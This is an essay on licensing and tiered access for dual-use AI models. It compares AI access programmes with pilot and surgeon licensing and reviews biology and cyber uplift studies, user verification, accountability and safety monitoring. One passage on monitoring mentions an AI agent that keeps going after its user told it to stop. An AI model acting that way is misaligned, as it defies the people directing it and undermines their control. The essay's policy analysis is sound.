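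Kiser used American birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study what happened when states began to license midwives who aren't nurses. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, especially among college-educated mothers and in low-risk pregnancies, but she found little evidence of any change in the health of mothers or babies.

The licence that Kiser studied gave mothers more choice of midwife, so her study tests wider access under a licence rather than stricter entry, and it does not contradict the earlier result. Serious complications are also uncommon in low-risk births, so a small effect could be hard to detect. If anything, the study is mildly encouraging for a developer that wants to admit more people to a restricted tier.

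The case for premise 4 is weaker when regulators raise a standard that already exists. The FAA found no measurable link between the 1,500-hour rule and accidents, and licensed surgeons in Michigan still had very different complication rates. Supporters can reply that nobody has tried flying airliners with unlicensed pilots. They can also say that a basic standard may prevent many deaths even if later additions prevent few, which is consistent with the midwifery evidence.

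Like the early midwifery laws, AI access programmes introduce checks where there were none. But the midwifery researchers could count mothers' deaths, while an AI developer can't easily tell how many of the applicants it refused would have attacked someone, or how many found another tool. We may therefore never get an equally good estimate of the effect of AI checks.

### Machine, operator and operation

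Aviation regulators certify aircraft, license pilots and authorise operations. Premise 5 is easier to judge if we consider these separately, because different AI measures resemble different kinds of control.

Several writers focus on the machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how the FAA approves an aircraft design and then separately approves a manufacturer to build it. It suggests similar checkpoints for training a model, releasing its weights and offering it through an API, while conceding that people use language models for very different purposes from aircraft. Toh and Jain don't make the comparison with pilots, but they would also start with the AI system, assigning each one to a tier.

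Other proposals concern the people and organisations that use the model. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that people who hand tasks to AI agents need training to assess the agents' abilities and recognise failures, and that there should be clear rules about when a task requires certification. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes "per-deployment licensing", in which a cloud platform gives access only to identified customers on documented terms. The platform can grant or withdraw access for a whole organisation, a single project or one API key.

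| Part | In aviation | In medicine | Similar AI measures | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified machine | Type and airworthiness certificates | Approval of drugs and devices | Mandatory testing (Amodei); assigning systems to tiers (Toh and Jain) | A model's abilities change with its tools and computing time |
| Licensed operator | Pilot certificate and type rating | Medical licence and board certification | Individual access to Daybreak Blue or Defense Access; training for delegators (*Intelligent AI Delegation*); a competence test (Codex Americana) | Existing programmes check identity more than skill |
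| Authorised operation | Airline operating certificate; permission for a risky drone flight | Hospital privileges for named procedures | Red Team and Specialized Access; per-deployment licensing (*Beyond Training*) | The developer often relies on the customer's description of the work |

People who invoke pilots and surgeons usually have the middle row in mind, but existing AI programmes are least like aviation there. They are most like it in the bottom row, because they approve organisations for stated kinds of work. The essay in Time draws on the military's approach, which has an advantage here over a simple licence for users because it covers all three rows.

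### Four ways in which AI is different

A pilot who flies into a storm to save time may die along with her passengers, so she has a strong reason to be careful regardless of what examiners require. Someone who uses a model to attack a company on another continent takes no such risk. Graded licensing doesn't depend on shared danger, since surgeons are graded too and are physically safe when an operation goes wrong. But hospitals know who performed the operation, colleagues review the results and patients can sue. An AI programme would need comparable checks to make up for the lack of shared danger.

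A model also has no fixed purpose. An examiner can define a good landing, but the same model may write both a wedding speech and a software exploit. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) therefore favors regulating high-risk applications, so that rules address actual harms and the people most responsible are directly liable. This approach leaves ordinary users alone, but it may come too late when a single misuse would be catastrophic.

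Toh and Jain handle the problem by rating a system on four scales: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and a combination of declared purpose and proven safety. The system's tier is the highest of the four ratings, so a developer can't lower it by calling a dangerous model educational. But a model that gets a 3 for capability and a 1 on everything else still belongs in tier 3, where only vetted organisations may use it, even if most of its users just want translations. Developers' current programmes avoid this by leaving the model open to everyone and restricting the dangerous work.

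Models and skills also change quickly. A pilot can fly the same type of aircraft for years, whereas OpenAI's standard models went from GPT‑5.5 to GPT‑6.2 between May and November 2026. Even a single model is harder to certify than an aircraft. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did better on many tasks when it had more computing time to work on an answer. A safety test run with little computing time may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with more. Connecting a model to other software can also add to its abilities.

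Aviation deals with out-of-date skills by withdrawing privileges from pilots who haven't flown recently. An AI regulator could issue short-term licences and retest people when models change substantially. But new models come out every few months, so users might spend a lot of time on exams about systems that are about to be replaced.

Finally, people can copy software and run it without a licence. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, compares freely available models to pirate radio. One unlicensed station that his agency shut down consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He is arguing against licensing developers, but licensing users raises a similar problem. Codex Americana replies that most people will keep using hosted services, which a licence can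 cover. That may be enough to protect people from a flattering chatbot, since those at risk aren't trying to evade the rule, but it is much less reassuring about criminals trying to evade it.

### Other conclusions from the same premises

Even if all five premises were true, grading users would be justified only if it worked better than the alternatives. The Brookings article argues instead for standards on what AI products do. Its example is Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that emitted a weak radio signal. The toy had to meet the agency's limits on interference, but its users didn't need a licence. When a manufacturer can make a product safe no matter who uses it, checking the product is cheaper and fairer than checking its owners.

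Codex Americana denies that this is possible for language models, because the process that gives a competent user an insight gives a careless one an error that sounds just as good. It admits that a developer could in principle build a model that warns users to distrust agreeable answers, but claims that the market won't reward one. Regulation or lawsuits could change that market incentive. The dual-use problem in cybersecurity is harder to solve through design, since a defender may need the same code as an attacker.

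Ball and Ramakrishnan propose focusing regulation on the large companies that develop frontier models, as governments already do with banks and insurers. A regulator could then examine a developer's security and internal procedures without rewriting its rules for every new model. Because they also leave room for some regulation of models and uses, their proposal could be combined with access tiers, with the regulator checking how well a developer vets its users.

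### Licensing the AI instead

The comparison with surgeons assumes that the user is the surgeon and the model is an instrument. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025), writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, instead treat the AI as the clinician who needs a licence. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they think the FDA's existing rules for medical software suit a tool that one company makes for a narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. A generative model can do many more things, and one company may build it, another adapt it and a third extend it, which leaves nobody clearly responsible.

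Under their scheme, a medical AI would first pass technical tests of defined skills and then work under supervision at accredited centres, much like a resident. Its licence would state what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Hospitals would grant it local privileges and could switch it off if its results fell below a set standard. It would take updated tests every year, and a board could suspend its licence or require the developer to fix the AI. For a restricted licence or high-risk work, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable. As the AI gained independence, more of the liability would move to the developer.

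Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) support the same approach for AI that works without supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to at least match the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the national medical licensing examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed the cases. Its first licence might let it take medical histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would have to be renewed every year or two.

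Bergman adds that reviewing a model before release misses much of the danger, because clinical risk arises where a hospital uses the model. He cites a commercial system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a warning that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results with a hospital's own patients. Similarly, a surgeon who changes hospitals has to apply for privileges again.

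One practical advantage of licensing the AI is that an examiner can give a model the same case a thousand times with small variations, which no human candidate would tolerate. But exams designed for people may mislead when a model takes them. We assume that a doctor who passes can also do many simpler things the exam leaves out, which may not be true of a model. An undetected fault would also affect every clinic using the same version, whereas one bad doctor harms only her own patients.

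Licensing the AI deals with an incompetent or unreliable model, but it offers little protection against a malicious user who has a competent one. Vetting users helps with that second problem but does little about the first. In medicine, where most users want the patient to get better, licensing the AI is probably the better use of the analogy. In cybersecurity, where the request itself may be criminal, someone still has to decide whom the model should obey.

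The user's competence also matters in the medical version. If the AI is like a resident, the clinician using it is like the attending physician, who must know enough to notice a mistake and take over. Bressman worries that clinicians who work with AI may lose skills, or never acquire them, and may trust its answers too readily. A hospital that licensed its AI would therefore still have to check that the clinicians supervising it could do the work themselves.

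## Expertise as a ground for access

One reason to give experts more access is that they are better able to catch a model's mistakes, but people often give other reasons too. Expertise means knowledge and practical skill in a particular field, such as virology or breaking into web applications. A developer might treat it as a sign that a user will avoid accidents, that she has a legitimate need for the capability, or that the model would add little to her ability to cause harm, and each of these would justify a different rule.

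To prevent accidents, a developer should test people on the work they will do with the model and retest them when that work changes, much as pilots must qualify on each type of large aircraft. Such a test doesn't depend on why they want to use the model.

A user's skill is only a rough guide to her need for access. A water company's only IT worker, for example, may need a model's help more than a famous security researcher does. A developer that wants to base access on need should ask what job a user does and which systems she has permission to test, then end her access when the job ends.

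The claim that experts have little to gain is about uplift, how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the tools they already have. A virologist who can already grow a virus learns little from instructions for growing it. If a developer granted access only where uplift was small, it would open each capability only to the people who already have it.

### Four people ask for the same exploit

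Suppose four people ask a model for a working attack on a known flaw in server software. The first is the only IT worker at a town library and wants to know whether its server is vulnerable. The second is a penetration tester with a signed contract. The third has just lost her job at a shipping company, knows little about hacking and wants revenge. The fourth writes programs for a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment.

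| User | Passes a competence test? | Can prove a legitimate need? | Has little ability to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library IT worker (novice, good intent) | No | Yes | No |
| Penetration tester (expert, good intent) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sacked employee (novice, bad intent) | No | No | No |
| Gang's programmer (expert, bad intent) | Yes | No, unless he also has a security job | Yes |

The competence test keeps out the library worker, who might crash the server by trying the exploit during opening hours, but it admits the gang's programmer, the most dangerous of the four. A rule that admits users because they have little to gain would also admit the programmer. Only proof of need, the check least related to expertise, separates good intent from bad.

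The competence test keeps out the sacked employee. She could study for it, but that might take months, and by then she may have calmed down or made an instructor suspicious. A model that gives a novice a finished exploit removes this delay, and a test would partly restore it. The test therefore provides some protection against malicious people, but only those who lack skill.

### Skilled people who meant harm

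The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how far a skill requirement protects against misuse. The four hijackers who flew the planes all held FAA pilot certificates, three of them commercial. An instructor in Arizona discouraged one of the four, Hani Hanjour, from continuing because he thought Hanjour's work in a jet simulator was poor, but Hanjour finished the course anyway. Two other members of the group did badly in flying lessons in California and gave up, so they could not serve as pilots, but they still helped to hijack one of the planes.

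Instructors and examiners rated Andreas Lubitz above standard as a pilot. On 24 March 2015, as co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, he locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had suffered from severe depression during his training, and a doctor had recently recommended psychiatric hospital treatment, but he hid his renewed illness from the airline. He probably had no plan to kill anyone when he qualified, so even a perfect test of intent at that point might not have stopped him.

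Harold Shipman, a family doctor in northern England, murdered about 215 patients, according to a public inquiry, mostly by injecting them with diamorphine, the medical form of heroin. Being a doctor helped him get the drug and allowed him to sign many of the death certificates himself. In 1976 a court had convicted him of forging prescriptions to feed his own painkiller addiction, but the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, let him keep practising.

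The case of Bruce Ivins is less certain. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Ivins, an Army microbiologist who had spent decades on anthrax vaccines, sent them and acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and some of his former colleagues doubt his guilt. If the FBI is right, the attacker would have satisfied all three rules above, because he had the skill, a legitimate need for anthrax and very little to learn.

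In December 2025 two Americans who had worked in cybersecurity pleaded guilty to taking part in ransomware attacks. One had worked for a security company, managing responses to computer break-ins, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims. A developer might accept either job as proof of legitimate need.

These people are a tiny fraction of all pilots, doctors, scientists and security workers, so their cases don't show how common malice is. The cases are also no reason to stop testing skill, because testing prevents other kinds of harm.

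### Security checks on flight students and laboratory staff

After 2001 the United States added checks for student pilots that are unrelated to skill. Before most foreigners can take flying lessons, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) looks at their criminal records and immigration status and compares their names with terrorist watch lists. American citizens generally only have to prove their citizenship.

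People who work with the most closely regulated pathogens and toxins need clearance from the FBI, which checks for legal disqualifications such as a serious criminal charge or conviction, illegal drug use, or commitment to a mental institution. They must renew it at least every three years. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola, must also assess each person's suitability and keep watching them for signs of trouble.

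An exam tests an ability that the candidate can practise beforehand, whereas officials running a security check look for a reason to refuse her, sometimes in records she has never seen. They can clear a terrible pilot with a clean record and refuse an excellent one whose name is on a watch list. American laboratories must therefore train their staff in biosafety as well as get them cleared. Passing a security check also means less than passing an exam, because it shows only that officials found no reason to refuse the candidate.

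Background checks are weakest against people with no record. Lubitz did part of his training in Arizona, so he presumably passed the TSA's check. Ivins, however, did have a troubling history. Psychiatrists and other experts who reviewed his records after his death concluded that it should have disqualified him from secret work, but the people responsible for clearing him hadn't pieced it together.

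AI developers usually have even less information. They can confirm that a passport is real and that a company exists, but they can't search criminal or intelligence files as a government can. Anthropic's Specialized Access tier may be an exception, since the company reviews those applications with the US government.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A competence test is more useful if models turn novices into capable attackers than if they mainly help people who are already skilled. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much models help novices in a real laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods.

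The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked individually on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. They had to work out the methods and choose the right materials themselves. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

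Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models more than doubling it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

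Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems likely, but the trial can't rule out a fairly large one or a small harm.

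The results were worse than forecasters had expected, both with and without models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents predicted that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. There was some reason to expect models to help. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

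Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests overstate what a novice can get from a model. Unlike an expert, a novice may not ask precise questions or recognise a bad answer. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People who used them placed their first orders sooner, but were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from text. Everyone in the trial was a novice, so the results can't show that experts would have gained more.

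### Comparing novices with experts

Novices do much better with models when the work is entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models, or about three and a half times as high. The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

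Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show which group gains more from using models. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone while novices with models averaged 25%, so the novices must have discarded or spoiled many correct answers.

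Direct comparisons between skill levels are rare. In 2024 OpenAI tested whether GPT‑4 helped 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer questions about making biological threats. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, note that the uplift was at most mild and not statistically significant. Even so, the results do not support the idea that experts have less to gain.

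Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field may use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. These are the reviewers' judgements rather than measurements. Chan and colleagues also describe an analysis that contradicts the reassuring reading of the trial by Hong and colleagues. According to this analysis, people overstate the barrier of hands-on skill, and current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus.

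Later models do seem to help experts. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored about 64% on a virology planning task with a model and 37% with only the internet. Even the best plans weren't fully workable. Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", who can presumably hire experts.

There is less evidence in cybersecurity. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 people in hacking contests, but only three were experts, too few for a reliable comparison. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of trained attackers, rather than of vulnerable targets, has limited the number of attacks. To show that targets are plentiful, they cite a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had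 a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

A model may make an expert more dangerous without teaching him anything. A criminal who can already break into one company a week might use it to break into 50. A study that only measures whether someone can complete a task once would find no uplift for him. The claim that experts have little to gain would therefore be the weakest of the three grounds for giving them access, especially in cybersecurity.

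### Wybitul's proposal to verify users

Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that answers to dual-use questions should depend on who is asking. His example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher or someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system might ask it.

An attacker can easily invent a legitimate-sounding reason for a request. A model that refuses everyone fails researchers who have a real need, but if it answers, an attacker can piece together restricted information by asking several questions.

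Wybitul would have AI models refuse such questions by default and unlock them for verified users, one category at a time. Specialists would sort the knowledge in their field by risk and decide what proof each category requires. In his sketch for biology, anyone can ask about basic facts, but users need an identity check to ask about laboratory methods for the gene-editing tool CRISPR and a biosafety certificate to ask about viral surface proteins. He puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user. When an answer's category is unclear, the system could allow the answer but keep a fuller record.

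He estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But the burden would fall almost entirely on people who study or treat infections. The scheme is also untested, and its most original part, a model that keeps restricted knowledge in separate modules, exists only in theory.

Wybitul argues that for requests a developer would otherwise refuse, access controls are a clear improvement, because users can either accept the refusal or get verified. This is right about usefulness, but safety is less straightforward, because a malicious person with the right certificate would now get an answer that the model previously gave to nobody. Wybitul replies that developers can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries.

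A biosafety certificate alone isn't enough to justify access to a capable AI model, because it mainly shows that someone has learned how not to infect herself and her colleagues. Also requiring a security check like the FBI's would make access safer, though the FBI concluded that the anthrax attacker was already trusted to work with the material.

### Capable people without certificates

Requiring credentials also shuts out skilled people who lack them. Wybitul concedes that some certificates aren't available in every country, and suggests that developers manually approve affected researchers in the meantime. The problem is at least as serious in security, where many capable people taught themselves. A course and exam for a certificate such as the OSCP cost well over $1,000, which is a lot for a student or a volunteer who maintains free software.

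A track record can replace a certificate. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, suggests authorising researchers through bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic already accepts public work instead of certificates from some red teams. In one way a good record is better evidence than an exam result, since a person who reported a valuable flaw could have exploited or sold it and chose not to.

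Granting access based on a track record favours people who can afford to work without reliable pay while they build one. Newcomers may also need the restricted tools to find anything worth reporting, when their experienced competitors are already using them. Patient attackers can build a record too. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping to maintain XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, then hid a back door in it in 2024. Nobody had verified who Jia Tan was, so an AI developer that relies on past work still needs to check applicants' identities.

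### What training in safe use would teach

Training may serve a well-meaning novice better than refusal. Time's essay also favours training, and adds that the military backs it up with checklists because even qualified people get tired, bored or stressed. A course for the library's IT worker might teach her to confirm that she has permission to test a server, try an exploit on an isolated copy first, limit what an AI agent can reach, and report any flaw she finds to the people who can fix it. She would also need some practice at catching the model's mistakes.

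Teaching people to use models more effectively would help a malicious student as much as an honest one. It can also conflict with teaching them to be cautious. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better on the study's tests. A course that taught people to distrust every answer might therefore make them less accurate on some tasks, even if it prevented a few serious mistakes. It would need to teach them to recognize when a model is likely to be wrong.

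A short general course is probably not enough. Everyone in the trial by Hong and colleagues had four hours of training in using language models, including how to write good prompts and deal with invented answers, but the group with models still struggled to get correct advice about DNA. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed a course or exam in the safe use of AI among the entry requirements for its security programme. The certificates that Anthropic accepts for Red Team Access show that the holder can break into a system, but not that they can supervise a model doing it.

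## Accountability as a ground for access

A skills test can't tell a developer what someone plans to do with a model. But a person who expects the developer to trace misuse back to her may decide against it, which is a reason to give more access to people whom the developer can hold to account. Accountability in this sense has five parts:

- an identified user, so that an account leads to a real person or company
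- a record of what the user did
- someone who reviews the record
- a sanction that the user wants to avoid
- a route of appeal against mistakes.

If one part of an accountability system is missing, the others can be useless. The death certificates and prescriptions that Harold Shipman signed could have exposed him, but for years nobody put them together. Appeals help the company as well as the user. If the company never hears from people it wrongly removed, it can't find out how often it makes that mistake.

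Even a complete system of accountability deters only people it can punish. Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot who deliberately crashed Germanwings Flight 9525, expected to die with his passengers, and a hacker whose government protects him may never face a court.

### Losing a licence and losing access

When the FAA wants to suspend a pilot, it normally sends her a written notice with its reasons, and she can respond before it decides. She can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, where a judge hears the evidence and the FAA has to prove its case. She can usually keep flying in the meantime. In an emergency the FAA can ground her immediately, but the board must then decide her appeal within 60 days. She can challenge the board's decision in federal court.

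A hospital that wants to remove a surgeon's privileges has a strong reason to be fair, because federal law protects it from most claims for damages if it follows a proper procedure. That generally means giving her the reasons and offering a hearing before people who don't compete with her, where she can bring a lawyer and question witnesses. The hospital can suspend her before the hearing if patients are in danger.

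An AI customer has much less protection than a licensed pilot or surgeon. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its published rules for the Cyber Verification Program don't provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. OpenAI tells individuals which requirement they no longer meet when the problem is their plan or security settings, so they can fix it and apply again. But its support staff can't reverse a failed identity check.

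In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user describes getting the welcome email for Daybreak Blue and losing access a day later without explanation. Nobody has confirmed the post, and the verification fault that OpenAI admitted may have caused the loss.

| Part | Airline pilot | Hospital surgeon | AI customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified user | Pilot certificate and photo ID | Licence, references and a check of the national data bank | Identity or business check |
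| Record | Logbook, test results, flight recorders | Patient notes and results | Prompts and answers, unless the developer keeps none |
| Reviewer | Airline and FAA | Colleagues and state medical board | The developer's software and staff |
| Sanction | Suspension or loss of the certificate | Loss of privileges or licence, which other hospitals can discover | Loss of one company's restricted models |
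| Appeal | Safety board, then courts | Hospital hearing or state board, then courts | Often only a new application |

Sanctions and appeals are the weakest parts of accountability for AI customers. AI developers seem to have no equivalent of the data bank for doctors, so a customer Anthropic expels might still get access to Daybreak. The police can act if the misuse was a crime, but the customer may be outside their jurisdiction.

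Losing access is also a weaker sanction than losing a licence, which justifies a simpler procedure. Someone who loses access can still use the general models and work in her profession, while a pilot without a certificate can't fly at all. This defence of the companies' simpler procedure is reasonable for a hobbyist but less so for a testing firm that has built its services around Mythos. Such a firm needs a way to get a mistaken decision corrected, whoever hears the appeal.

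### Tying an account to a person

Individuals who apply to Anthropic must show a physical identity document, not a photocopy. If the company also asks for a live selfie, it can compare the applicant's face with the photograph on the document, which makes a stolen document harder to use.

The checker can compare a business's details with public records to confirm that the company exists, but this doesn't show that the applicant works there. Anthropic therefore wants the administrator to apply with an email address at the company's domain, if it has one. A customer who gets Claude through a cloud provider must also run a command in its cloud account to prove that it controls the account.

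These checks don't show who is using the account a month later. For individuals, OpenAI addresses this with a hardware key. The key holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device, and when the user registers it, OpenAI checks signed information from the key about its model. A user who can no longer sign in needs a recovery key and must then wait 48 hours. Support staff can't let her in sooner, and if she loses every key she may lose the account for good. This is harsh, but it prevents a thief from persuading staff to open the account.

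The owner could still lend someone the key. OpenAI forbids users to share or sell their access, but it can enforce this only if it notices unusual activity on an account.

Revoking access to a hosted model is technically simple. The developer changes a setting on its own computers, and the user's next request gets the ordinary safeguards or no answer. Revocation can't take back an exploit the model has already written, so how quickly misuse is detected matters a lot.

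### Why developers want to keep records

Many business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the developer deletes their prompts and the model's answers after processing each request. Software can still screen each request as it arrives, but each request in an attack may look harmless on its own. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another.

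OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that bad actors may test the safeguards repeatedly or coordinate several accounts. An AI agent may also go wrong gradually, for instance by continuing after its user has told it to stop.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic decided to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes Anthropic's prediction that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also expected the policy to threaten its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Companies rarely choose to upset their best customers, so the security reason Anthropic gave for the policy is probably sincere.

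Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the Cyber Verification Program unless their organisation has an exemption. By default, it also requires that people can review the warnings its software raises. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't support this yet, so customers without an exemption can't join through Bedrock.

### Letting customers hold the data

Both companies have looked for a way to monitor customers without holding their secrets. In OpenAI's system, called Private Safety Processing, automated software looks for patterns across the customer's prompts and answers, which stay on computers that the customer controls. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it was. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to send OpenAI the underlying material, for example to appeal a decision. OpenAI was also developing a version that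 would store the content on its own computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has.

OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August. By the end of November, the company generally required it for API projects that used GPT‑6 Cyber with zero data retention.

Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. In early December Anthropic was still inviting customers to register their interest.

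Customer-held storage suits a company that wants to catch a dishonest employee, because the company has the full record and a motive to read it. It is less reassuring when the customer is the criminal. An authorised attack on a test server and a criminal attack could produce the same category of alert, and OpenAI would depend on the suspect for the details needed to tell them apart. OpenAI can still withdraw access if the explanation is poor, but it then risks punishing an honest firm whose contract forbids it to explain.

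### The dispute over Daybreak Blue

A security researcher's conversations with a model may describe unfixed flaws, often in a client's software. If the model's developer stores these conversations, anyone who breaks into its systems could use them to attack other companies. The researcher may also have promised her client not to share what she finds.

In late October OpenAI emailed individual members of Daybreak Blue to say that from 29 November it would use their Daybreak sessions "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse" (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). It would do this even if they had turned off the setting that allows training on their data. Daybreak's own security requirements had turned this setting off automatically (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*),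 so OpenAI was planning to override a protection that came with joining.

Business accounts were exempt, so individuals, who had the least money and no legal department, got the weakest privacy terms. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that individuals would also lose API access to Daybreak Blue on 20 November unless they had a business account.

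Researchers objected that they couldn't hand over findings they had promised to keep confidential. Some also feared that OpenAI would use their work to train models that competed with them, and a recent incident gave them reason to. According to Infobae, two mathematicians had uploaded drafts on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, to OpenAI's programming tool, and OpenAI soon afterwards announced its own proof. OpenAI denied having trained on their drafts.

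OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, told Johnson that Daybreak users could still opt out of training. He said the company had only meant to clarify that it could use data from high-risk activity to prevent abuse. But the email covered more than abuse prevention, since it gave better safeguards as one example of improving the models. Cornelißen relays a report that OpenAI sent a second email promising a separate opt-out, with details to follow shortly before the rule took effect, but kept the right to use conversations flagged in a safety review. He observes that users would now have to find and switch on a protection they previously had by default.

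Accountability gives OpenAI a good reason to keep sessions for a while and read the suspicious ones, but not to train general models on all of them. Aviation rules also restrict what records can be used for. Airliners record what pilots say in the cockpit, but the FAA may not use the recording to fine pilots or suspend their certificates. If developers made a similarly firm promise about training, more researchers might accept the monitoring.

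### When 100,000 people apply

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a restricted tier and 20 of them are malicious. The developer can use a standard check, which refuses 90% of malicious applicants and 2% of honest ones, or a strict check, which refuses 95% of malicious applicants and 10% of honest ones. These numbers are all invented for illustration, since the real ones aren't public.

| | Standard check | Strict check |
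|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants admitted | 2 | 1 |
| Malicious applicants refused | 18 | 19 |
| Honest applicants admitted | about 97,980 | about 89,980 |
| Honest applicants refused | about 2,000 | about 10,000 |

The standard check turns away about 111 honest people for every malicious one. It sounds accurate, but honest applicants are so numerous that even a small error rate affects thousands of them. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence about someone's character. The strict check keeps out one more attacker and about 8,000 more honest people. Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage the attacker could do.

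Allowing repeated attempts helps attackers too. If each malicious applicant could try the standard check five times, with a 10% chance of passing each time, about 41% would eventually pass, or eight of the 20. A developer can lower this figure by comparing each new application with the old ones. Repeated attempts may also do little for an honest applicant if the software can never read her passport, so she needs a way to appeal to a person who can look at it.

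Monitoring after approval has the same difficulty. If it flags both attackers who were approved and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest users in a year, the developer has 492 suspects, only two of them guilty. Removing all 492 would be unfair, so someone has to read the records and listen to explanations. Screening and monitoring therefore depend on reviewers and appeals as much as on software.

These figures assume that 20 malicious people apply no matter how strict the rules are. Some might not apply if they had to show a passport, and this deterrence may be the main benefit of identity checks. The developer could hardly observe it, because people who decide not to apply leave no record.

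### Users who got in anyway

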